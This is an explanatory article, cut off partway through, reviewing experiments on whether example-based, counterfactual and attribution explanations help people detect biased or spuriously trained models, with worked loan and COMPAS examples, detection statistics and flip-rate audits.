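# Whether example-based and counterfactual explanations help people detect unfair or spuriously trained models

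## What are people asked to detect, and what are they shown?

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples, such as old loan applications with their outcomes or X-rays with their diagnoses, and applies it to new cases. Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use such models, but the learned rule is often too complicated for anyone to understand. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that partly explain it, for instance by showing a similar past case or a score for each feature that influenced the decision. They hope, among other things, that these explanations will help people notice when a model decides for a bad reason. To test this, experimenters show people explanations of flawed and sound models and record whether they can tell which models are flawed.

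### Protected attributes and spurious signals

Some models rely on a protected attribute, a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that a decision should not depend on. US credit law explicitly lists several, including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only listed attribute that a credit-scoring system may use as a variable.

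A model can also use a protected attribute indirectly through a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about it. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a lender, Earnest Operations, whose underwriting model used the average loan default rate of an applicant's college. That rate does not refer to race, but the office alleged that its use penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest agreed to stop using the rate.

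Whether a proxy counts as a flaw depends on the standard. Under the 2026 rule, US credit law covers a neutral criterion only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a group. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations are challenging the rule in court. Experimenters must also choose a standard. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe several, including statistical parity, a common one that requires the probability of a favourable decision to be equal across groups. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, instead test one defendant at a time, changing only the defendant's race and checking whether the prediction changes. A model can pass this test for every defendant and still fail statistical parity,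 because the groups may differ in other features.

The other kind of flaw involves no protected attribute. Instead, the model relies on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical connection to the patient's age, but a model that estimates age can learn to use it if the tag happens to correlate with one age group.

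Something similar happens with real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A neural network could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the images. Predicting pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image therefore works fairly well on this dataset, although it is a poor way to diagnose patients.

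### Why good test results can hide both

Developers normally check a model on examples held back from training. Those examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so a spurious signal works on them too. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance). Their combined model reached 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined data.

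A drop in performance at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or differently written labels. So Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. A tenfold difference in prevalence improved results on internal test data but not on data from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

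Outside data help less in detecting reliance on a protected attribute, because the labels themselves may be biased. If loan officers used to favour men, and the labels are their old decisions, a model that also favours men will agree with the test labels more often than a fair one. Another lender's data may reflect the same bias. The Massachusetts office also alleged a version of this problem, that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions.

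### One applicant under two models

Ines, an invented loan applicant, earns £52,000, wants to borrow £10,000, has one missed payment on her record, and went to a women's college. A lender is considering two models, both built from the same file of past applications.

The sound model gives one point per £1,000 of income, subtracts one point per £1,000 borrowed and ten per missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. The gender model does the same but adds 12 points for men. Ines gets 52 − 10 − 10 = 32 points from either model, so both refuse her. Nobody can tell from the decision alone which model made it.

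Anyone can read the rules in this example. A lender using a neural network, which nobody can read this way, would need a post hoc explanation, meaning one computed for an already trained model. The table shows what five kinds of explanation could look like for Ines.

| Explanation | Sound model | Gender model |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | A woman with an income of £51,000, the same loan and one missed payment: refused | The same case |
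| Counterfactual | With an income of £60,000: approved | The same sentence, or "as a man: approved" |
| Sensitivity | Approved with an income of £60,000, or a loan of £2,000, or no missed payments | The same three changes, and also "as a man" |
| Training-point | Five past refusals, all with missed payments | Five past refusals, four of them women |
| Feature attribution | Income −8, loan +2, missed payments −5, gender 0 | Income −8, loan +2, missed payments −5, gender −6 |

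A case-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. In its simplest form, the computer finds the nearest neighbour in the training data without using the model. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions*, note that in their design this is the only explanation that does not differ between a fair and an unfair model. If gender is used to measure similarity, Ines's nearest neighbours will mostly be women, so she is unlikely to see a man with the same record whose loan was approved, which would reveal the unfairness.

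A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement of the values certain variables had, and of other values that would have changed the result with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which requires a way to compare £8,000 of income with a change of gender. Several counterfactuals are usually available, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that the choice among them may take into account whether a person can change the variable. This is sensible if Ines wants advice on getting a loan, but it favours changes to income over changes to gender, and only a change of gender would reveal the difference between the two models.

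A sensitivity explanation removes some of this discretion. It is a counterfactual that changes one feature at a time and lists the changes that flip the decision. In Ines's case, it clearly shows that the gender model uses gender. It would not show this for a woman with the same record and an income of £40,000. She has 20 points and a man in her place would have 32, but both scores fall short. She loses the same 12 points as Ines because of her gender, but the explanation doesn't list gender because changing it would not flip the decision.

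A training-point explanation lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction, where influence is roughly how much the prediction would change if the example were missing from training. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, it depends on the model. It does not give the reason, so someone has to work out what the examples have in common. If it lists five refusals and four of them are women, that could easily be chance.

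Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the output, or shows this as a heat map over an image. The numbers in the table compare Ines with an average applicant, who earns £60,000, borrows £12,000 and has half a missed payment, in a population that is half male. Each score is the points per unit multiplied by her difference from that average, so gender comes to 12 × (0 − 0.5) = −6. SHAP, a widely used method, gives the same result for additive rules like these when the features vary independently. In general, SHAP measures how much the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The scores do not show what would reverse the decision. Income looks more important than gender here (−8 against −6), although being a man would have been enough for Ines to be approved.

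A concept explanation measures how strongly a model's output depends on a property that is either named by a person or discovered automatically. It needs a model with internal layers, so suppose that the lender trains a neural network on full applications, including employment histories. An analyst who suspects that the network penalises career breaks could collect applications with and without them and find the direction inside the network that separates the two groups. The method then measures how often a small step in that direction makes refusal more likely. The human-named version tests only properties that the analyst thinks of.

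Unfairness is harder to detect when the model uses a proxy for gender. If the model gave 12 points to anyone who did not attend a women's college, instead of to men, Ines would still have 32 points, but changing her gender would have no effect. The sensitivity explanation and the attribution would both list her college, but readers would have to recognize for themselves that it stands in for gender.

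Most of these explanations are local, meaning each concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the whole model, as the points rule does when the lender prints it in full. Dodge and colleagues also count as global a summary of how outcomes in the training data divide by race, age and other attributes. A local explanation can reveal one unfair refusal but give no information about the next thousand decisions. A reader of the full points rule sees the 12 points immediately but has to work out whose applications they decide.

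### Hits and false alarms

Detection means judging flawed models as flawed and sound models as sound. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying it with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Calling a flawed model flawed is a hit, and calling a sound model flawed is a false alarm. Suppose that, in each row below, 100 people judge the gender model and another 100 judge the sound one.

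| What people see | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Correct judgments (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Explanation A | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Explanation B | 60 | 20 | 140 |

Explanation A made people suspicious of every model, so it did not help them tell which models were flawed, and their judgments were no more accurate than chance. An experimenter who tested only the gender model would miss this, because both explanations doubled the number of people who caught it.

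The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Here d′ is 0 in the first two rows and about 1.1 in the third. The threshold for raising an alarm is measured separately because accuracy alone can miss a change in it. For example, people with no explanation and people with explanation A are right equally often but make different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about accuracy for AI assistance in general.

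Even B might be less useful in practice than in experiments, where often half the models are flawed. If only 5 in 100 models were flawed, B's rates would produce 3 hits and 19 false alarms.

### What the participants answer

Few researchers ask participants outright whether a model is flawed, and many ask for a fairness rating instead. Dodge and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the sentence "How the software made the prediction was fair". Schoeffer and Kuehl proposed several questions on each of four aspects of fairness, including whether the outcomes are justified and whether the procedure is consistent. A low rating may reflect the model's use of gender, but it may equally reflect sympathy for the applicant or a dislike of automated lending. Ratings are evidence of detection only if people rate the unfair model lower than the fair one, and by a wider margin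 than people who saw no explanation do.

Asking people to name the feature behind a decision is more direct, but it tests their understanding and not their judgment, because someone can correctly answer "gender" and see nothing wrong with it. Adebayo and colleagues instead asked participants how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and why. The reasons are useful because a person may reject a flawed model for something unrelated to the flaw.

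The fairness of participants' later decisions is another separate outcome. To measure it, experimenters have participants decide cases with the model's help and compare, for example, their approval rates for men and women. A loan officer who has spotted the 12 points still has to decide whether to approve Ines, as the model would approve a man with her record, or refuse them both, as the sound model would.

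### Why experimenters plant the flaw

This scoring requires the experimenter to know which models are flawed, and nobody can be sure of that with a model taken from real use. Experimenters therefore build the flaw in. Schoeffer and Kuehl proposed an unfair lending model that decides solely or mostly by gender, and a fair one trained under a parity constraint. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the training images showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest.

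Planting a signal does not guarantee that the model uses it, so careful studies check. Adebayo and colleagues add a hospital tag to images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class associated with the tag, then count how often the prediction changes to that class. They count a model as flawed if this happens more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happens less than 10% of the time for every signal and class tested.

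Planting a flaw makes the test clearer but somewhat less realistic. A planted flaw tends to be strong and to be the only one, whereas a real model may rely a little on a hospital's scanner and much more on the lungs. The experimenter also has to decide how much to tell participants about the flaw. A flaw is known if the person examining the model has been told, or already suspects, what might be wrong, and unknown otherwise. A participant whose instructions mention hospital tags has a much easier job than an engineer who receives a finished model and no hint.

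## Do similar cases and changed-feature explanations expose racial bias in a risk model?

Racial bias should be one of the easier flaws to notice when a model's inputs explicitly include race, because most people already have an opinion about using it. Dodge and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice this bias in a model that predicts reoffending. They took their four kinds of explanation from an earlier study of which explanations make an automated decision seem just.

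### Rating decisions that no model made

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) looked for explanations that could satisfy European data-protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions. They reviewed technical and legal proposals and chose four styles that work with any model. Two are the case-based and sensitivity explanations that Ines might receive from her lender. A third, input influence, is a feature attribution. The fourth, a demographic explanation, gives outcome statistics for people in the same categories as the applicant, such as her age group or occupation.

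Binns and colleagues did not use a model; they invented the people, the decisions and the explanations. Every scenario had a bad outcome for the person concerned. In one, an insurer refuses its cheapest premium to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. Her case-based explanation describes Claire, a slightly older customer with similar mileage and a little more night driving, who had an accident the following year. Participants rated their agreement with five statements, including "The decision-making process was fair".

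Nineteen people first discussed such cases in a laboratory. Some disliked judging one person by another's record. One said that Joel's poor performance at work did not mean Jing would do badly too. Sensitivity explanations had the advantage of showing people what could get them a different decision. The same participant thought it fair to refuse a loan if the lender also named the extra income or smaller loan that would have changed the answer.

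In the larger of two online experiments that followed, 325 people each judged 12 cases with a single style of explanation, or with none, and the style made almost no difference outside the loan cases. In the smaller one, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers refuse the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. They consistently rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity explanations for fair process and appropriate use of factors. Binns and colleagues suspect that people who see one style repeatedly stop noticing it and judge the case instead. They concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

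These ratings can't be right or wrong, because there is no fair or unfair model behind the insurer's decision to refuse Sarah. But the results make later experiments harder to interpret. If people tend to dislike case-based explanations regardless of whether the model is fair, a low rating for a biased model explained by similar cases is weak evidence that they noticed the bias.

### One risk model, trained twice

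Dodge and colleagues trained real models on the COMPAS data, a standard dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, and knew how much weight each model gave to race. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset, which contains criminal histories, race, sex, commercial risk scores and later reoffending for people arrested in Broward County, Florida (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*).

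The model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend from five features: race, age, seriousness of the charge, number of prior convictions and whether the person has a juvenile record. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability, and the model classifies anyone above that as likely to reoffend. Dodge and colleagues trained one version on the raw data and another on data processed to reduce racial bias. The weight on race was 0.177 in the first version and −0.036 in the second.

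Even 0.177 is small. Adding it to a total of 0 raises the probability of reoffending from 50% to 54%, so race changes the prediction only for people very close to the threshold. Suppose a defendant's other features add up to −0.1. The raw model gives a probability of 47.5% if he is white and 51.9% if he is Black, so it classifies him as likely to reoffend only if he is Black. Changing race alone flipped the prediction in 23 of 1,015 test cases, and Dodge and colleagues report that the raw model's confidence in those cases never exceeded 54%.

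A program then generated all four kinds of explanation. The table shows much shortened versions for Iliana, a young Black defendant with a misdemeanour charge, a juvenile record and no prior convictions. The raw model predicts that she will reoffend.

| Explanation | How the program generates it | Result for Iliana |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Turns each of the model's weights into plus or minus signs | Black: +; white: 0; aged 18–29: ++++ |
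| Demographic | Counts outcomes in the training data for each category | 55% of Black and 40% of white people reoffended; 58% of those aged 18–29 did |
| Sensitivity | Changes one feature at a time until the prediction changes | Not likely to reoffend if she were white, or if she were over 39 |
| Case-based | Finds people in the training data with identical features or, failing that, the most similar person | 10 identical people, of whom 6 reoffended |

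Only the attribution and sensitivity explanations describe how the model uses race. The demographic explanation shows a racial gap in recorded reoffending, which would exist even if the model ignored race. The case-based explanation does not show this gap, because the people with features identical to Iliana's are all Black.

Dodge and colleagues randomly assigned 160 US crowdworkers to eight groups, one for each combination of model and explanation style. Each person judged six defendants, two of whom were race-flipped, meaning that changing only their race would have changed the prediction. For each defendant, participants first guessed whether the person would reoffend. They then saw the model's prediction with its explanation, rated the software's fairness from 1 to 7, and gave their reasons.

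### What the ratings picked up

Participants rated the raw model as less fair than the processed one (p = 0.03), and predictions for race-flipped defendants as less fair than other predictions (p < 0.001). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

People who saw the more biased model were, on average, less happy with it, which is the closest this experiment comes to showing that they detected the bias. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because every participant got one and there was no group without explanations for comparison. Each participant also saw only one model. Showing them both would have tested more directly whether people can tell the models apart.

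The styles differed mainly in the gap between ratings for race-flipped defendants and ratings for the others. This gap was wider with the two local styles, sensitivity and case-based, than with the two global ones. That makes sense for sensitivity explanations, because readers see directly that a white defendant would have received a different prediction. The attribution list is the same for every defendant, so readers cannot easily tell for whom race was decisive. The evidence that local explanations expose unfairness better is weaker than the usual summary suggests. The overall effect of style on the gap had p = 0.07, and the only clearly significant difference between individual styles was between sensitivity and attribution (p = 0.02).

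An explanation that helps people tell cases apart may not help them tell models apart, though. The raw model adds the same 0.177 for every Black defendant, whether or not this changes the prediction, so someone who objects only to Iliana's prediction may not have noticed that the model applied the same rule to the others. The first analysis found no significant difference between explanation styles in how well they separated the raw model from the processed one.

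### People who do not mind the use of race

Dodge and colleagues had expected the gap between race-flipped and other defendants to be widest for sensitivity explanations of the raw model, because these could reveal that race decided the outcome. This would be a three-way interaction, meaning that the effect of the case depends on both the explanation and the model. There was no sign of it in the main analysis (p = 0.66).

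The three-way interaction was significant (p = 0.03) only when the analysis included participants' opinions about using race. After the six cases, everyone had rated the idea of considering race in criminal risk prediction on five scales, such as unethical to ethical. About a third (33.1%) were neutral or thought it fair, and these people did not rate the raw model as less fair than the processed one. Among people who objected to using race, being told that Nolan, another defendant, would have got a better prediction if he were white lowered the fairness rating, while the others could read the same explanation and see no problem.

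This is plausible, and it makes fairness ratings hard to interpret. A participant who gives the raw model 6 out of 7 may have missed its use of race, or may have noticed it and approved. One person who saw the processed model worried that leaving race out "may not accurately reflect the reality". An extra question, such as whether race affected the prediction, would have separated participants who missed the use of race from those who accepted it.

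The evidence for the effect is weaker than p = 0.03 suggests. The analysis started with a large statistical model that included many possible interactions with attitudes and thinking style, then removed terms step by step, which raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 people in each group, only about seven per group accepted the use of race. Participants also gave their opinions on race last, so the explanations they had just read may have influenced those opinions. A new experiment that asks for these opinions beforehand, ideally some days earlier, would be much more convincing.

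Participants' written reasons show that many other things affected their ratings. Some gave every defendant much the same rating, either because they trusted software based on data or because they distrusted it and wanted a human to decide. Others complained that the software lacked important information, such as how long ago the last offence was. One participant who saw sensitivity explanations of the processed model called it unfair to consider age and race, which is close to a false alarm because race had almost no weight in that model. People can react to seeing race on a list of inputs without knowing how much it matters. All 160 participants did know the list, since halfway through they correctly picked out a feature that the software did not use.

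### Why similar cases looked unfair

Case-based explanations received the lowest fairness ratings overall, but this evidence is also only suggestive. When the analysis included participants' attitudes, the p-values were 0.06 for the comparison with the attribution explanation and 0.08 for the comparison with the demographic explanation.

The explanations gave people good reasons for doubt. Ten matching people is not many, and six out of ten is modest support for a prediction that could keep someone in jail. Dodge and colleagues note that in 16% of the test data, the matching cases pointed to the opposite of the model's prediction, and in 24% only a weak majority agreed with it. This can happen because a logistic regression fits one set of weights to everybody. If young people often reoffend in general, but a small group of them does not, the model may still predict that a member of this group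 will reoffend. The program would then justify that prediction by citing similar people, most of whom did not reoffend.

A participant who sees this and gives a low rating is being sensible but has not detected racial bias, because the same thing can happen to white defendants and under either model. Case-based explanations may just have made people more likely to give low ratings whichever model they saw. The main analysis showed no significant evidence that the lower ratings were concentrated on the raw model.

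However, case-based explanations appeared to separate race-flipped defendants from the others somewhat better than the attribution did (p = 0.07), even though they contain no comparison between races. This is probably because race-flipped cases are always close calls. The raw model's confidence in them averaged 52%, and the processed model's was about 50%. When a model is that unsure, people with identical features will often be split nearly evenly, so participants will tend to see weak majorities like Iliana's. Participants had also just made their own predictions and may have disagreed with the model's. Either would lower the rating of a race-flipped case even if participants never considered race.

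The same problem affects the other styles, including sensitivity, because several small changes will often reverse a prediction near the threshold, making the decision look arbitrary. A better comparison would have been between Iliana and a white defendant just above the threshold. His prediction would be as close to the threshold as hers, but changing his race to Black would only raise his score and leave the prediction unchanged. If participants rated her prediction as less fair than his, race would be a much better explanation than closeness.

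### Later experiments with similar explanations

Later studies have often reused these explanation styles, but they changed so much else that they are only loose replications. The largest, *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024), analysed answers from 3,068 people. Each person saw one recommendation about a job candidate, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, with one of five explanations or none. When the recommendation was attributed to AI, case-based explanations were not rated low again. People rated decisions with case-based and sensitivity explanations as fairer than decisions with demographic explanations (by 0.615 and 0.620 on the regression's scale). When it was attributed to a human expert, none of the five explanations significantly changed perceived fairness compared with giving no explanation.

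The fifth explanation in that experiment, a statement that an audit had checked the system, significantly raised the AI system's fairness ratings compared with no explanation. The experimenters had simulated the system, so the statement did this without any real evidence of fairness. Participants gave low ratings when the system made an obvious mistake by rejecting a strong candidate or recommending a weak one, but the experiment included no biased system for them to find. The article also summarises an earlier hiring experiment in which explanations hardly affected perceived fairness when the candidate got bad news. If that holds generally, explanations may affect ratings least when people have most reason to look for discrimination.

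Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making*, varied whether the system was biased, but told participants about the bias in words. In an insurance scenario, for example, some tasks included a statement that men paid 30 euros more than women with a similar profile. Other tasks included a statement that the system treated both alike, or gave no information about fairness. Participants also saw either similar and contrasting examples, a feature attribution, or no explanation. They rated the system as fairer with either kind of explanation than with none, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

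The increase did not depend detectably on whether the system was supposed to be biased (p = 0.41 for the interaction). The explanations seem to have reassured students either way, the opposite of explanation A in the earlier example but equally unhelpful for telling a flawed model from a sound one. This evidence is weak because 25 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the interaction test treated their 450 answers as independent. The statement had also already revealed the bias, so the students did not have to detect it themselves.

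An explanation's content may matter more than its style. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Koene and colleagues in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people understand that a distribution was uneven, and raised it when they helped people understand that it was equal. The contrast between the two older studies fits this result. Sensitivity explanations compared well in the scenarios of Binns and colleagues, where they could show an applicant that borrowing less would change the decision. In the COMPAS experiment, they lowered fairness ratings when they showed that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white, at least among those who objected.

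A more recent experiment shows that poorly chosen content can lead people to support a discriminatory model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy is 93.7%, which is lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes.

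The 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus the three most similar people in the training data and histograms of the candidate's scores. All the added information was correct, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair. For the similar people, Correll and colleagues deliberately showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Only a fraction of the Black men had failed, so the real results helped to hide that the model predicted that all of them would fail.

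In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in each of the other two. Nobody worked out the full rule. The third group agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. Average agreement that the model was racially fair was 3.9 out of 7 in the first group and 4.8 in both others. Ratings for gender bias and for bias in general did not differ significantly between groups.

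This does not show that similar cases mislead people on their own, because only the third group saw them, and always alongside histograms. Accuracy statistics alone produced the whole increase in the race rating. The study also had no sound model for comparison, so part of the drop in complaints could be a general drop in suspicion, which would have reduced false alarms too. Still, the case-based explanations in the COMPAS experiment had the same gap, because they showed what had happened to similar people but not what the model predicted for them. Showing those predictions would help if the similar people included some of another race, because it is hard to overlook a model failing a Black man and passing a white man with the same grades.

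All these experiments measured people's opinions of a model or agreement with it, not whether they made fairer decisions. Daish and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions, using a more direct kind of explanation. Their 48 participants decided parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart stating how biased the AI was towards an ethnic group. The experimenters generated the charts randomly and balanced the recommendations to avoid favouring anyone. Decisions with the chart showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than unaided ones, but were only marginally fairer than decisions with the recommendations alone.

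## Can one counterfactual expose a biased model, or does it take many?

Dodge and colleagues chose which defendants their participants would judge, and deliberately made sure that a third were race-flipped. People who check a model in practice don't have cases selected for them this way. A compliance officer at a bank might read the explanations of a few recent refusals, and what the officer learns about the model depends on which applicants those were.

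### What one flip proves

A decision flips if changing only the protected attribute changes it. A flip in Ines's case would prove that the model used gender, but either model could produce the counterfactual about a £60,000 income.

Wachter and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for race. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

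Their example is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for the smallest change to the record that would make the predicted grade exactly average. The search changed Black students' race to white, but for white students it changed only the grades and exam scores. Someone who read only the white students' counterfactuals would have seen no sign that the network used race.

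The Black students' counterfactuals show that race mattered to the network, even though they changed grades and exam scores as well as race. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at each value and kept the result closer to the student's original data. Because the search penalises every change, keeping the student's own race would always have given the closer result if the network had ignored race.

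However, the result depends on how the search measures distance. Their first measure counted one point of grade average the same as one point on the exam, and the search gave a Black student with an average of 3.3 a counterfactual average of 5.3, and another student a negative average. After they rescaled each feature by its spread, the first student's counterfactual had an average of 3.4 and about five more exam points, but it still changed the student's race to white. A lender could also choose a measure that counts a change of race as a very large distance, and the search would then rarely suggest it.

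Wachter and colleagues note that even if changing a protected attribute clearly flips a model's decision, this does not prove illegal discrimination, since using that attribute is sometimes justified. A single flip also does not show which group the model favours overall.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a good example of this second problem. The researchers told 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to act as hiring managers and answer yes or no to invented applications for real US jobs. Each application came in two versions that differed only in the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave different answers to the two versions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs (5.8%). It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of these pairs and only the Black-named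 applicant in 443.

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names overall, by 2.1 percentage points. But a single flip would have had almost a one in three chance of pointing the other way. At these rates, a researcher would need roughly 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in the right direction.

Of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Yet each of these four gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, so a model can produce many flips while treating the two groups about equally on average. Some flips may also be unrelated to race, because a model may react to a particular name for another reason. Comparing pairs of white names would show how often that happens. The COMPAS model does not have this problem, because race is a separate input and the only one changed.

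### How rarely a flip turns up

The COMPAS model adds 0.177 for Black defendants, so race can flip a prediction only if the other features add up to between −0.177 and 0. Changing race makes the prediction more favorable for Black defendants in this narrow band and less favorable for white defendants in it. The gender model from the loan example has a similar band, from 28 to 39 points before the bonus for men, which includes Ines.

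Few people in the COMPAS data are in the band. The 23 race-flipped cases made up 2.3% of the total, and had only eight different sets of features between them. If someone picks *n* cases at random, the probability of getting at least one race-flipped case is 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ. For six cases, it is about 13%. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 30 cases, and reaching 95% takes about 130.

Race decided the prediction in two of the six explanations that participants saw in the experiment. Random selection would produce two or more such cases less than 1% of the time. Dodge and colleagues had a good reason to include more of them, because they wanted to know how people react to these cases and had time to show only a few. But this limits what their result means for sensitivity explanations in ordinary use, where about seven in eight people who read six explanations from this model would not see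 any in which race decided the prediction.

The rate varies between models. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained another logistic regression on COMPAS and found that 2.7% of decisions flipped. For a model that predicts high incomes from US census data, 8.0% flipped, but in that test Barach changed sex, race and age group together. The table applies the same formula to all four rates.

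| Model | Cases that flip | Chance of at least one in six | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, first model | 2.3% | 13% | About 130 |
| COMPAS, second model | 2.7% | 15% | About 110 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | 30% | About 50 |
| Census income | 8.0% | 39% | About 36 |

A low flip rate can understate how much the model uses the attribute, because the rate also depends on how many people are near the threshold. The 0.177 applies to every Black defendant, whether or not it changes the prediction. Suppose a defendant's other features add up to 1. The model gives a 73.1% probability of reoffending if he is white and 76.4% if he is Black. The prediction is the same, so a sensitivity explanation would not mention race, but anyone who saw both probabilities would know that the model uses race.

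For simple additive models like these, a single case is enough if the explanation changes race and reports the score as well as the decision. Barach's method does this, and ranks decisions by how much the score changes. A single case is less conclusive for more complicated models. A neural network might use race only for young defendants, so an unchanged score for a 50-year-old would not show whether race affects other defendants' scores. Readers might also dismiss a difference of three percentage points, and none of these experimenters tested whether they would.

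### Letting software look for flips

An auditor can use a program to change race in every record and list the decisions that flip, which is much easier than reading 130 explanations to find one flip. The auditor does need to be able to query the model and know which attribute to change.

Barach suggests using the results to decide which cases humans should review. In the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score shifts would find 55% of the people whose rejection depended on a protected attribute. Choosing cases by group membership would find 6%. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the same calculation ranks the cases and determines whose rejection counts as depending on the attribute.

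Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, automate the test cases too. Language models write invented résumés and then versions that signal, for example, a different age or a disability. Another program ranks them against a job description and computes nine measures, including the flip rate. In a demonstration with 100 base candidates, changes in scores and in the shortlist stayed within the set tolerances. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline warnings. One of these was for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic signal added, so an auditor who treated every warning as evidence of bias would have raised a false alarm.

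Flips also explain only part of the difference in outcomes between groups. Barach measured this difference as the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the other group's rate, so 1 means equal rates. In the second COMPAS model, correcting every flipped decision raised the ratio only from 0.645 to 0.703, about a sixth of the way to equality. The rest of the gap comes from other features, such as prior convictions, whose values differ between the groups.

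Group statistics include this whole gap, but they cannot show whether the model uses race directly. A flip rate isolates direct use but misses the rest of the gap. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistics were probably the best tool for finding systematic bias, and that explanations of single decisions might not help to enforce fairness at all. An auditor can easily compute both group statistics and a flip rate, but still has to present the results so that people understand them.

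### Summaries of what each group would have to change

One idea is to combine many people's counterfactuals into a short summary. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, do this with AReS, a method that summarises recourse, meaning the changes that would get a refused person a favourable decision.

An AReS summary is a set of two-level rules. The outer level names a group, such as male foreign workers. The inner level describes a situation and the change that would reverse the refusal. For example, people in the group who have held an unskilled job for a year or less would need a skilled job and at least four years in it. Users can restrict the outer level to one attribute, such as race, and then compare the rules for each racial group.

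To generate the rules, the program first collects combinations of feature values that are common in the data. It then looks for a small set of rules, at most 20 in the experiments, that does well on four criteria:

- The changes really do reverse the model's decision.
- The rules cover as many refused people as possible.
- The features that people must change are easy to change.
- The changes are small.

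Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the program uses an approximate search. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that an inaccurate summary can hide a bias or show one that does not exist, and they recommend showing the accuracy of each rule.

They tested the method on 21 people, using a bail model they had written by hand. In this model, white defendants had to change one feature to get a favourable prediction, while everyone else had to change two. One group of participants saw the AReS summary, and the other saw averages of individual recourses for each racial group. Both groups were then asked whether the model was biased against a particular racial subgroup and, if so, how.

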